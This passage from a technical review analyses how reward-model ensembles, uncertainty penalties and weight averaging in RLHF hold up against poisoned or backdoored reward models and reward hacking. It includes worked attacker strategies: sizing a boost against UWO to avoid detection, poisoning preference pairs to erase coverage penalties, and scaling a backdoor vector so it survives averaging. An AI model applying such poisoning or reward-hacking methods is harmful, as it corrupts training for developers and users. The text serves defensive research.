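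However, the penalty makes the ensemble highly vulnerable to suppression. At λ = 5, one member that lowers its score by 3 lowers the ensemble's by 7.8. Hahami and colleagues point out that UWO can fall below every member's score when β is small, and that no distribution over those scores could justify such a low value. This happens because UWO assumes a normal distribution, which fits badly when most members agree and one is far away, as tends to happen when only some members are corrupted.

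Their full expression behaves better here. Raising a member's score never lowers the combined reward, so a corrupted member can't penalize a response by overrating it. If m of k members boost a response, they multiply its odds by at most k/(k − m), or 1.25 for one member in five. A single corrupted member that scores a response at −3 still lowers the combined reward by 2.84 at β = 0.1, nearly as much as under the minimum. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the UWO form for small ensembles, because a few members estimate the finer details of the distribution poorly. With five members, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%. That advice makes sense when all members are uncorrupted, but a developer who suspects that one is corrupted would probably do better with the full expression, since it can't fall below the lowest score.

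### What the penalty costs on clean responses

Clean reward models also disagree, including about good responses. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings, then had each one score a correct answer to who created Superman. The scores varied widely. Some of this variation may come from arbitrary offsets between the models' scores, but a penalty computed on the raw scores would count all of it as uncertainty.

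Ensemble members usually disagree more on inputs unlike their training data, so developers use disagreement as a warning sign. But a response may be unusual because it is better. Suppose five clean members score an original solution at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and all score a routine one at 2.2. The original solution has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. UWO prefers it at λ = 0.1, with a score of 2.8, but at λ = 0.5 its score falls to 2.0, below the routine solution's. The standard-deviation rule at λ = 1 also prefers the routine solution. A developer who raises λ to limit a poisoned member's influence therefore also loses some good responses.

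Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that ensemble penalties, which are meant for responses outside the reward model's training distribution, also change the scores of responses inside it, where the reward model is fairly accurate, and that this can lead to a worse policy. Better uncertainty estimates also do not necessarily produce better results. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites earlier work by Gleave and Irving in which reward models had a shared base and separate final layers. This improved calibration (how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy), but the improvement correlated only weakly with performance on summarisation.

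Despite these costs, a penalty can make training less likely to leave a policy worse than it started. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three responses in which the worst one had the least reliable reward estimate. A policy trained to ignore that unreliability did worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that took it into account. They describe a trade-off, since ignoring uncertainty can produce higher rewards when the estimates are close to the truth. Their analysis assumes random errors centred on the true reward, with a known variance for each response. An attacker's errors all point the same way, and a small boost adds little variance, so these percentages would not apply to a poisoned member.

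Their method also uses disagreement differently. It penalizes moving away from the starting model more heavily for responses whose scores are uncertain, rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward. A corrupted member that creates disagreement about a good response would tend to keep that response near its original probability, whereas UWO would make it less likely. This could also slow the removal of a harmful response that the starting model already produces, if one member disagrees about it strongly enough.

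Neither UWO nor the standard-deviation rule accounts for why a member disagrees. If four members score a response at 1 and the fifth scores it at 4, UWO at λ = 0.5 returns 0.88 and the standard-deviation rule at λ = 1 returns 0.4. These low results are appropriate if the fifth member is poisoned, but not if the response is a correct proof that only the fifth member scored correctly. Low scores from a minority are also ambiguous, as they were for the median. Hahami and colleagues illustrate their method with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two score it low, but two members poisoned to suppress the scores of good responses could produce the same pattern. To distinguish these cases, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human check of the response or a record of who supplied each member's training data.

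## Penalties for uncertainty measured inside one reward model

Measuring disagreement in an ensemble takes a lot of memory, because the developer has to keep every reward model loaded while the policy trains. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a single reward model instead. They estimate a score's reliability from how much of the training data resembled the response, and they lower the reward when little of it did. A single model has no clean ensemble members to offset a corruption, so this penalty helps against poisoning only if the estimated uncertainty is high for the poisoned responses.

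### From features to a penalty

The last layer of a reward model takes a list of numbers φ, the features of a prompt and response, and multiplies them by a list of weights w to get the score wᵀφ. Zhang and colleagues argue that the features generalise well, because they come from a language model trained on a huge amount of text, while the weights depend on a limited set of preference pairs. They therefore look for error in the weights. The calculation has three steps:

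1. Collect the features of every response in the preference dataset, preferred or rejected, and form the matrix A = λI + Σφφᵀ. Here λ is a constant that makes the matrix invertible, not the penalty coefficient used with ensembles.
2. For a new response with features φ, compute the uncertainty u = √(φᵀA⁻¹φ). It is small if the training data contained many responses with similar features.
3. Give the policy the reward wᵀφ − b·u, where b sets the size of the penalty.

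Suppose there are only two features, a clear explanation and praise of a brand. The data contains 99 responses with a clear explanation and no praise, (1, 0), and none with praise. With λ = 1, A has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and a response that also praises the brand, (1, 1), has an uncertainty of about 1. If the weights are 2 and 0.5, the raw scores are 2 and 2.5, so the response with praise scores higher even though no data supports the weight on praise. Subtracting the uncertainty penalty with b = 1 changes the scores to 1.9 and about 1.5, so the response without praise scores higher.

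Zhang and colleagues prove that the true reward lies within b·u of the estimate, plus a constant, with a probability that rises with b. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. In practice, they tune b² over 1, 5, 10 and 15.

They also propose a less cautious version, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO). It finds the single set of plausible weights that minimises the policy's average lead over a set of reference responses, rather than assuming the worst about each response separately. This lowers the average lead by b√(gᵀA⁻¹g), where g is the policy's average response features minus the references'. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel. If one response has +1 on a poorly covered feature and another has −1, the first method penalises both, but AdvPO penalises neither if the references average zero on that feature.

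In a synthetic test, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the data for a smaller one in place of human judges, and 30% of the labels were then flipped at random. The uncertainty rose as the smaller model's scores drifted from the larger model's, and it tracked the gap better than an ensemble of three models, each about half the smaller model's size. In a separate test with human preference data, AdvPO's summaries won 75% of comparisons against ordinary training and lost 18%. On dialogue, AdvPO won 31% and lost 20%. When ordinary training also used the reference responses, AdvPO's summaries won 55% and lost 39%, so part of the gain on summaries came from those responses. None of these experiments tests poisoning, and random flips leave A unchanged if the features stay fixed, because A contains no labels.

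### Bayesian heads, adapters and dropout

Other methods differ mainly in how they obtain u. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* starts from a normal distribution over possible weights and narrows it with each preference pair. Its matrix is

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)·ddᵀ

where d is the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair and p is the predicted probability of the labelled winner. The uncertainty is √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), as before with H in place of A. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is unsure which response wins. However, *RewardUQ* leaves it out of its tests, following earlier work, because the factor changes whenever the weights do and recomputing it is costly.

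Some alternatives to a full ensemble save compute by keeping one pretrained language model and varying only a small part of it. One approach trains several low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to the model's layers. Another uses dropout, switching off random features and measuring how much the score changes. *RewardUQ* compared methods of this kind and found that none was consistently best. A Bayesian head did best in most settings, but a group of small output networks did better on one dataset, and results depended heavily on the starting model. The comparison measured accuracy and calibration on ordinary preference pairs, without training a policy or adding poisoned data.

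### How poison reduces its own penalty

Now suppose an attacker adds n preference pairs to the data. In each one, the preferred response praises the brand and the other response is the same except for the praise, which appears nowhere else in the data. In the simplified feature space, each pair adds 1 to the entry of A for praise. The uncertainty in that direction becomes

u = 1/√(λ + n)

With λ = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.1 after 99 pairs.

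The same pairs teach the model to reward praise. If training adds w²/2 to the loss to keep the praise weight w small, the learned weight is the solution of n/(1 + e^w) = w. The table shows how praise alone affects the score when b = 1.

| Poisoned pairs | Uncertainty | Boost from praise | Boost minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | −0.50 + 0.88 = +0.38 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 2.26 | +2.06 |
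| 99 | 0.10 | 3.35 | +3.25 |

After 99 pairs, the penalty removes only 3% of the boost. The attack also gains more than it would without a penalty, since the penalised score rises by 4.25 and the raw score by 3.35. With b raised to 3.9, the highest value Zhang and colleagues tried, the penalty still removes only about 12% of the boost. AdvPO uses the same matrix, so its penalty for moving in this direction also falls tenfold.

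A penalty on the variance shrinks even faster. For normally distributed rewards, Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty of u²/(2β), which at β = 0.1 falls from 5 to 0.05 after the same 99 pairs.

Real features are rarely this separate. If the attacker's responses resemble ordinary training data, as when the attacker flips labels on a common topic, the reward model's uncertainty about them is low even before poisoning, so there is little penalty for the poison to remove.

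### Scarce data and false data

A coverage measure detects missing data but not false data, because a false label adds as much coverage as a true one. The full Bayesian head, with its factor p(1 − p), is only a partial exception. When 99 poisoned pairs all agree, p rises to about 0.97 and each pair adds little to H, so the uncertainty falls to 0.49 instead of 0.1. If half the labels on those pairs were honest and contradicted the attacker's, p would stay near 0.5 and the uncertainty would fall further, to about 0.20. Conflicting labels are still good evidence about the average preference, so they make the estimate of the weight more certain.

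Detecting the conflict requires a separate estimate of label noise. Some reward models predict both a mean and a variance for each score, and the variance can rise if similar pairs have contradictory labels. The labels contradict each other only if honest labellers have also judged the attacker's subject. With 99 false labels and 99 honest ones, the label variance is 0.25, the highest possible. With 99 false and 11 honest, it is 0.09. With no honest labels it is zero, as happens with a backdoor whose secret trigger word appears in no honest pair.

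Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts a reward when several annotators rate the same action differently, or when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees, so the method isn't strictly single-model. If three annotators give a response 1, 1 and 4, their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.73, and the method discounts the reward. If the attacker controls all three and they all answer 4, the standard deviation is zero, so their ratings cause no discount. As with ensemble penalties, one dishonest low rating can also suppress a good response.

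Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, and almost no safety violations with 10% to 30% random noise in the annotations. The method assumes that a reward's expected error is bounded by an increasing function of the two kinds of uncertainty. Consistent poison breaks this assumption because it produces a large error with little uncertainty of either kind.

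### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker can reduce a coverage penalty using only honestly labelled data. Zhang and colleagues' matrix counts both responses in a pair, so 50 honestly labelled pairs in which both responses praise the brand reduce the uncertainty about praise to 0.1. This would help an attacker who knows that the reward model already overrates praise and that only the penalty restrains the policy. The attack would not work on the Bayesian head, because the shared feature cancels in the difference d.

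Adding data can never increase the coverage uncertainty if the features stay fixed, but deleting data can. For example, removing 75 of 99 honest examples of a topic doubles its uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2, which makes the policy slightly less likely to discuss it.

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study attacks of this kind on ordinary statistical models. Their attacker only deletes or duplicates real records, choosing them to move the analyst's whole distribution of beliefs, including its width, towards a target. In data from a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses, 20 such changes moved the estimated effect on profit from −4.71 to 6.28. The 95% interval had included zero, but it now ran from 0.02 to 12.43, which an analyst would probably have taken as fairly reliable evidence that the loans raised profit.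 The attacker knew both the data and the model, and the experiments did not include reward models. Still, duplicated preference pairs would shrink a coverage penalty just as new pairs would, since each copy adds to A. Carreau and colleagues warn that removing duplicates would also discard genuine repeats and would not reverse deletions.

Uncertainty estimates can also fail after training. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes small changes to an input that make a model's uncertainty too low (an over-confidence attack) or too high (an under-confidence attack). Training a policy on a penalised reward creates a similar pressure, because the reward is highest for text that the reward model overrates with little uncertainty. *RewardUQ* warns that highly accurate uncertainty estimates could give attackers another target, though it considers the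 risk from current methods small.

### Detecting backdoors with clean reference data

Uncertainty has nevertheless helped to find backdoors. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) try to detect when a backdoored game-playing agent starts to misbehave. They first record 20,000 episodes in an environment without the trigger and fit a Gaussian process to these episodes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from its training examples. During play, they measure this variance for each pair of game state and action. Because the Gaussian process needs a complete episode, they join the moves so far to the endings of recorded episodes and average the middle half of the resulting variances.

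The PolicyGuard experiments covered seven games and measured the probability that a triggered step gets a higher variance than a normal one, where guessing gives 0.5. PolicyGuard scored 0.856 for triggers that alter the screen and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's movements. An older detector scored 0.900 on the screen triggers, but needed the agent's action probabilities. On agents whose malicious behaviour was hard-coded rather than trained, the older detector fell to 0.482, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

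These results are consistent with the coverage derivation because the Gaussian process learned only from episodes without the trigger. The theoretical argument also assumes that the reference data is clean, and that triggered behaviour lies further from it than normal behaviour does. A developer could similarly build A for a reward model from a trusted set of preference pairs. If praise for the brand never appears in that set, the uncertainty for such praise stays at 1 no matter how many poisoned pairs the reward model has learned from.

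Computing the uncertainty from a small random sample of the training data gives some of the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 random points when they tested a Gaussian process. If 99 of 100,000 responses are poisoned, a sample of that size contains about two of them, and with λ = 1 the uncertainty is 0.58, compared with 0.1 for the full data. But unpoisoned responses on an equally rare topic get the same penalty.

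*Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks* (Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) uses uncertainty to separate poisoned images from clean ones in two ways. The first compares an image's internal features with those of clean held-out images, much as PolicyGuard compares behaviour with clean episodes. The second uses the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network's predictions. The second method suggests that a deep network may sometimes be uncertain about poison even without a clean reference set, which the linear calculation doesn't capture.

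Uncertainty penalties are also difficult to apply to language reward models because the features come from the poisoned model itself, and training may have moved triggered responses close to ordinary good ones. Flipped labels on common topics involve ordinary text like that in a trusted set, so distance from that set doesn't reveal them. A trigger in the prompt may be easy to detect but still hard to penalise. If it changes the features of every response to the prompt in the same way, all of them get nearly the same penalty and their ranking doesn't change. In that case the uncertainty is more useful for flagging the prompt, so that the developer can withhold it from training until someone has checked it. PolicyGuard only detects suspicious steps, and Guo and Huang leave the response to other methods, such as switching to a safe default action.

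## What experiments on reward ensembles have measured

Experiments on ordinary reward-model errors are still relevant to poisoning because they measure how much a policy exploits one ensemble member's overestimates and how well each aggregation rule limits that exploitation.

### Five reward models that differ only in seed

Coste and colleagues ran an early test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a reference reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth, a setup that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced. The ensemble members were trained only on pairs labelled by the reference model. The same model later scored the policy's outputs, so the team could observe overoptimization directly.

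The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions. The reference model picked the better answer in each pair, and in one version of the dataset the team flipped 25% of these choices at random. The main ensemble had five reward models with 44 million parameters each. They trained on the same data, and their seeds changed only the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

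The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final reference score by up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. With noisy labels, optimizing against the ensemble mean led to overoptimization, but WCO and UWO did not. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero. Win rates are clearer and closer together. With noisy labels, the ensemble's answer beat a single model's answer on 57.8% of prompts with the mean, 58.3% with WCO and 58.2% with UWO.

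The differences were larger when the team trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and noisy labels, the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward won 56.2% of comparisons against policies trained on single reward models, while the one trained with UWO won 63.1%. WCO and UWO did not fully prevent overoptimization until the team added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its policy ended with a clearly lower reference score.

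Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five members' scores during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5 times with mean aggregation but only about 20% with UWO at λ = 0.1. They took this as a hint that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting one member's overestimates. The comparison is partly circular because UWO subtracts the variance from the reward, which would hold the variance down even if the policy weren't exploiting any member's errors. UWO also led to better reference scores, which is stronger evidence.

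The results held when the team raised the noise to 35% and when it extended PPO from 3,000 steps to 10,000. An ensemble of four members did nearly as well as one of five. When the team optimized a policy against each member separately, the member with the highest error on held-out pairs did not lead to overoptimization, although some members with lower error did. Developers therefore can't rely on held-out error to find the member that a policy will exploit.

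### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether ensemble members that share a pretrained model differ enough from one another. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with the source text. People provided the labels for the first two tasks.

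The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more in choosing the best of 64 summaries. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from different runs.

On average, a reward model scored the summary it chose at 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run scored that summary at 2.63, and models from different runs scored it at 2.35. Comparing a model with others from its own run therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as comparing it with models from different runs (0.25 points against 0.53).

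Ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles of five from the same run. On Reddit summaries, using the largest reward models and averaging their scores, the summaries selected by ensembles from different runs beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles from the same run and 85.3% for the average single model. The table gives win rates for the more diverse ensembles under each aggregation rule, measured with a larger reward model.

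| Rule | Reddit summaries, 220M | Reddit summaries, 3B | Helpful assistant, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum worse overall than the other aggregation rules. With the largest models, it ranked last among the rules in both columns. It did beat the mean with the smallest models, and it beat a single model in every comparison. The minimum may have done worse partly because a low score from any one member can pull it down, but the experiments did not separate this explanation from others.

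Reward ensembles showed limits in reinforcement learning that had not appeared in best-of-n selection. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the evaluator's score for a policy trained on a single model from −0.40 to −1.78, even though that model gave the policy higher rewards. For a policy trained on the mean of a diverse ensemble, the score fell from −0.37 to −0.82, so the ensemble reduced the damage by more than half but did not prevent it. With the largest reward models, lowering the coefficient improved the score of the policy trained on the ensemble mean.

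Subtracting the standard deviation did not always help. On the assistant task, with the smallest reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.025, the diverse ensemble scored 1.22 under the mean and 0.64 under the standard-deviation rule, compared with −0.35 for the single models. At a coefficient of 0.3, the choice of rule hardly mattered, and with the largest models all the ensembles and the single models scored between 0.73 and 0.76. Hahami and colleagues predict something similar, since a strong KL penalty in their formula makes every rule behave like the mean.

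### Errors that all the members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies had started to write. They found five changes that the ensembles did not prevent:

- On the assistant task, about half of the answers became lists. In the human data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labels contained no obvious preference for them.
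- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. Labellers had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- When the reward measured agreement with the source, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalise. The team's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

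Afrin and Shihab put numbers on the loss of diversity. If the errors of J reward models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. Five models with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.3 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 1.2. Disagreement falls as the correlation rises, so an ensemble can look most certain when averaging helps it least. They also prove that the members' scores alone cannot distinguish an error that all members share from a real difference in quality.

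The choice of evaluator affects how much reward hacking an experiment detects. Eisenstein and colleagues mainly evaluated outputs with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. They found more reward hacking when they instead prompted a separate language model to compare outputs. In a poisoning experiment, an evaluator trained on the poisoned data could likewise miss the attack.

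### Comparisons since 2023

Later researchers have mostly used WCO and UWO as baselines for their own methods. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and used a scorer built on Llama 3 8B as the reference. Their WCO and UWO ensembles had four members. Most of the baselines, including the ensembles, still overoptimized. Their own method, which penalizes tokens that a model of the reward data would not predict, kept both the reward model's score and the reference score rising.

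One proposed explanation for the ensembles' failure is that several members overrate the same unusual responses. Part of the evidence is that the reward model agreed with the reference scorer on 75.91% of comparisons when every token in the response was plausible given the training data, and on 58.10% when some token was not. This shows that reward models score unfamiliar responses badly, but it doesn't show that all four members made the same mistakes.

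Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, tested ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models that differed in seed. Their alternative trains several specialised sub-networks inside one reward model and then merges them. They compared policies trained on two versions of this merged model with policies trained on each ensemble, using a language model as the judge. The table gives the merged model's win rate minus its loss rate, so a lower figure means the ensemble did better.

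| Ensemble rule | Against the 4-expert model | Against the 6-expert model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −5.3 points | +4.4 points |
| UWO | +6.9 points | +10.2 points |
| WCO | +17.3 points | +16.8 points |

The mean did best and WCO worst against both opponents, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues' results suggest for PPO. Fu and Xue did not compare the ensembles with each other directly, and the judge called at least 60% of the comparisons ties. Their reward models were also weak, since a single reward model agreed with human preferences on only 44.6% of pairs in an outside test of helpfulness. Fu and Xue also trained without a KL penalty, which WCO and UWO had needed in the 2023 experiments. Despite these limits, the comparison gives some reason not to assume that a more cautious rule produces a better policy.

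*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a much weaker penalty, used in a recommendation system that ranks whole lists of items. The reward is the ensemble's mean minus 0.01 standard deviations. The reward models receive batches in turn, so each trains on a different part of the data. As the paper acknowledges, its comparison with a single reward model does not isolate the effect of the penalty. If one of five members were corrupted to give a higher reward, a penalty of this size would remove only 2% of the resulting increase in the mean.

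The main change since 2023 is that researchers expect less from these rules. Coste and colleagues wrote that conservative optimization "practically eliminates overoptimization", but later experiments with other models and data did not reproduce a result that strong. Ensembles still usually beat a single reward model, and *RewardUQ* describes them as the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. But *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes them as computationally prohibitive for large language models that learn from feedback during training, and proposes a single reward model instead.

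The reward models in these language-model ensemble experiments had at most 3 billion parameters. Larger models might make fewer exploitable errors but would not necessarily be harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr poisoned single reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and found that poisoning 0.5% of the examples could be enough at either size.

### Random label flips and targeted poison

The experiments with 25% label noise do not show that an ensemble can tolerate 25% poisoned labels, because random flips weaken preferences without reversing them. If labellers would choose response A over response B 60% of the time, flipping a quarter of all labels at random lowers A's expected share to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%. The score gap that best fits the labels shrinks from 0.41 to 0.20, but A stays ahead. The preferred response in any pair stays ahead as long as the flip rate is below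 50%.

Random label noise can still reverse a preference on a topic with very little data. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels in their experiments. At that rate, if a dataset contains ten pairs about a topic and the correct answer is always clear, there is about a 2% chance that most of the labels end up wrong. With 100 pairs, the chance is below one in ten million. An attacker who flips all 100 labels is certain to reverse the preference, and in a dataset of 46,000 pairs this changes only 0.2% of the labels. The random noise in the experiments changed about 11,500 labels.

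Experiments on single reward models confirm that a small, consistent poison behaves differently from noise. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison 0.5% of the data, which would be 230 pairs in a dataset of about 46,000, and their poisoned models kept their accuracy on clean examples. The reward models in *Best-of-Venom* also ranked clean pairs about as accurately as before, while the planted preference appeared in the policy's outputs. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes a related attack on harmlessness labels and tests it by training a reward model and a policy on the poisoned data. All three experiments used a single reward model, so they don't show whether an ensemble would have helped.

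The noise experiments also differ from partial corruption because all five members of each ensemble in Coste and colleagues' study trained on the same flipped labels. Their scores diverged because different seeds led them to fit the noise differently, which gave the aggregation rules some disagreement to use. A tampered checkpoint creates disagreement by making one member wrong while the others never see the bad data. Consistent poison in shared data may create very little disagreement.

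The findings about policy behaviour carry over to poisoned reward models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimization can concentrate on responses where the reward model's error is large and positive, even if the model is accurate on average. This can happen whether the error is accidental or deliberate. The variance measurements and the scores of the chosen Reddit summaries both suggest that policies find responses that one ensemble member overrates. If an attacker plants a reward boost that the policy sometimes triggers by chance, the policy will probably learn to exploit it too, and a penalty for disagreement between members should restrain the policy for the same reason it did in the 2023 experiments.

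The size of that effect may not carry over to a poisoned ensemble. Hahami and colleagues infer from UWO's good results that scores in practical ensembles are reasonably symmetric around a single peak, and one planted outlier would break that pattern. The attack may also be hard to detect. Against UWO at λ = 0.5, an attacker who corrupts one member in five does best with a 1.25-point boost, which adds a variance of only 0.25 on the affected responses. If the target appears in 1% of outputs, the average variance across all outputs rises by 0.0025, which probably wouldn't be visible on a graph.

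More search also affects the two kinds of error differently. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, which exclude heavy-tailed errors, the bound on how much the ensemble overstates the reward of the best-of-n winner grows with the square root of log n. Raising n from 16 to 12,500 increases that bound by a factor of about 1.8. A planted boost can affect the selection if the target appears just once among the candidates. If the policy writes the target once in a thousand responses, the chance that it appears at least once is 1.6% at n = 16 and almost 100% at n = 12,500.

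None of the ensemble experiments tested suppression, in which a member lowers the scores of good responses. They measured overoptimization, which comes from scores that are too high, and averaged quality over many prompts. A policy that had stopped mentioning one medicine's side effects could still do very well on such a measure. The good results for WCO in 2023 are therefore not evidence that it withstands suppression.

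### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have put a deliberately corrupted member into a reward ensemble and then trained a policy on the combined score. Researchers have tested medians with adversarial classifiers and with malicious evaluators of language-model outputs, but without training a policy on the result. Experiments that trained policies on poisoned reward models used one reward model at a time.

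A direct test could start from the set-up of Coste and colleagues, with k = 5 small reward models and a clean reference scorer. The number of corrupted members, m, would run from 0 to 5. The simplest corruption would add δ to a member's score whenever a response contains the target, such as praise for a brand. Values of 0.5, 1.25, 3, 6.25 and 15 would cover small boosts that suit attacks on UWO and large ones that suit attacks on the mean. Repeating the runs with −δ on a useful kind of response would test whether corrupted members can suppress it. In a second version, the corrupted members would learn from flipped labels, to show how large a δ an attacker can achieve without editing a checkpoint.

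Each attack would need one condition without a trigger and one with a secret word in the prompt. Some of the policy's training prompts would have to contain that word, or the policy would never receive the altered scores. The rules to compare are the mean, the median, the minimum, UWO with λ = 0.1 and 0.5, and the standard-deviation rule with λ = 1, each with and without centring the members' scores for each prompt. KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1 would be more informative than 0.3, because at 0.3 the 2023 results hardly depended on the rule.

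The main outcome should be how often the policy produces the target. This should be measured separately on prompts with and without the trigger, and compared with a clean ensemble under the same rule. The average reference score would be a secondary outcome, showing how much each rule lowers quality when there is no attack. If a trigger affects 1% of prompts and lowers quality there by 3 points, the average falls by only 0.03 points.

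The formulas for the ideal policy give testable predictions. The table assumes that β = 0.1, δ = 1.25, and the clean members all give the same score to the target and its alternatives. The boosted response starts at a probability of 1% and the suppressed one at 50%.

| Rule | One member boosts | Three members boost | One member suppresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11% | 95% | 7.6% |
| Median | 1% | over 99.9% | 50% |
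| Minimum | 1% | 1% | under 0.001% |
| UWO, λ = 0.1 | 8.7% | 93% | 6.0% |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | 3.4% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Standard deviation, λ = 1 | 0.08% | 3.8% | 0.06% |

Results from real runs would differ from these figures, because clean members disagree and PPO only approximates the ideal policy. A policy may also produce the target too rarely during training to learn that it is rewarded, so the experiment should vary the target's starting probability. A modest version of the experiment could use the 15 pretrained models that Eisenstein and colleagues released, five at each size.

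## Averaging the weights of reward models

In *WARM* (Weight Averaged Reward Models), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging the parameters of an ensemble's members instead of their scores. This produces a single reward model of ordinary size, which uses less memory than an ensemble. The team designed the method for ordinary errors and noisy labels, but it also dilutes corruption in only some of the members. Other researchers have tested this kind of merging as a way to remove backdoors, though in classifiers and AI judges rather than reward models.

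### Building the merged model

All members start from the same pretrained language model. Ramé and colleagues first train a scoring layer on top of it, so that every copy also begins with the same final layer. They then fine-tune the copies on one preference dataset, varying the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. In one variant, the copies start from different checkpoints of a single earlier fine-tuning run. Finally, they average each parameter φ across the k copies:

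φ_avg = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_k) / k

Averaging weights is not guaranteed to work, because a network's score is not a linear function of its parameters. Suppose the score for praising a brand is u × v, where u is how strongly an inner layer responds to praise and v is the weight that the final layer gives to that response. A model with u = 1 and v = 3 and a model with u = −1 and v = −3 both score praise at 3, but averaging their weights gives u = v = 0 and a score of 0.

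Starting from the same pretrained model usually prevents such mismatches because it limits how far the models' weights drift apart during fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of fine-tuned reward models in varying proportions, and each resulting model was at least as accurate as the same weighted average of the two original models' accuracies. This property, called linear mode connectivity, does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they start with the same random weights.

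### One corrupted member

If fine-tuning moves the parameters only slightly, each member's score is close to a straight-line approximation around the average:

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ_avg) + g · (φᵢ − φ_avg)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the score responds to each parameter. The differences φᵢ − φ_avg sum to zero across the members, so averaging both sides shows that the merged model's score is about equal to the mean of the members' scores. One corrupted member that adds δ to its own score therefore adds about δ/k to the merged score, as it does under the mean. Suppression shrinks by the same factor, and no single member has a veto. In tests without corrupted labels, Ramé and colleagues found that merging and score averaging gave nearly the same accuracy.

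As with the mean, an attacker who supplies a checkpoint can offset the dilution, here by exaggerating the change to its parameters. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) define a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. Adding larger multiples of this vector to a clean image classifier sharply raised the attack's success rate, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed stable. If five models are averaged and one contains five times the backdoor vector, the merged model would, to first order, contain the whole backdoor. A developer might catch a crude version of this attack by checking how far each member's parameters have moved from the base model.

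### Features that only some runs learn

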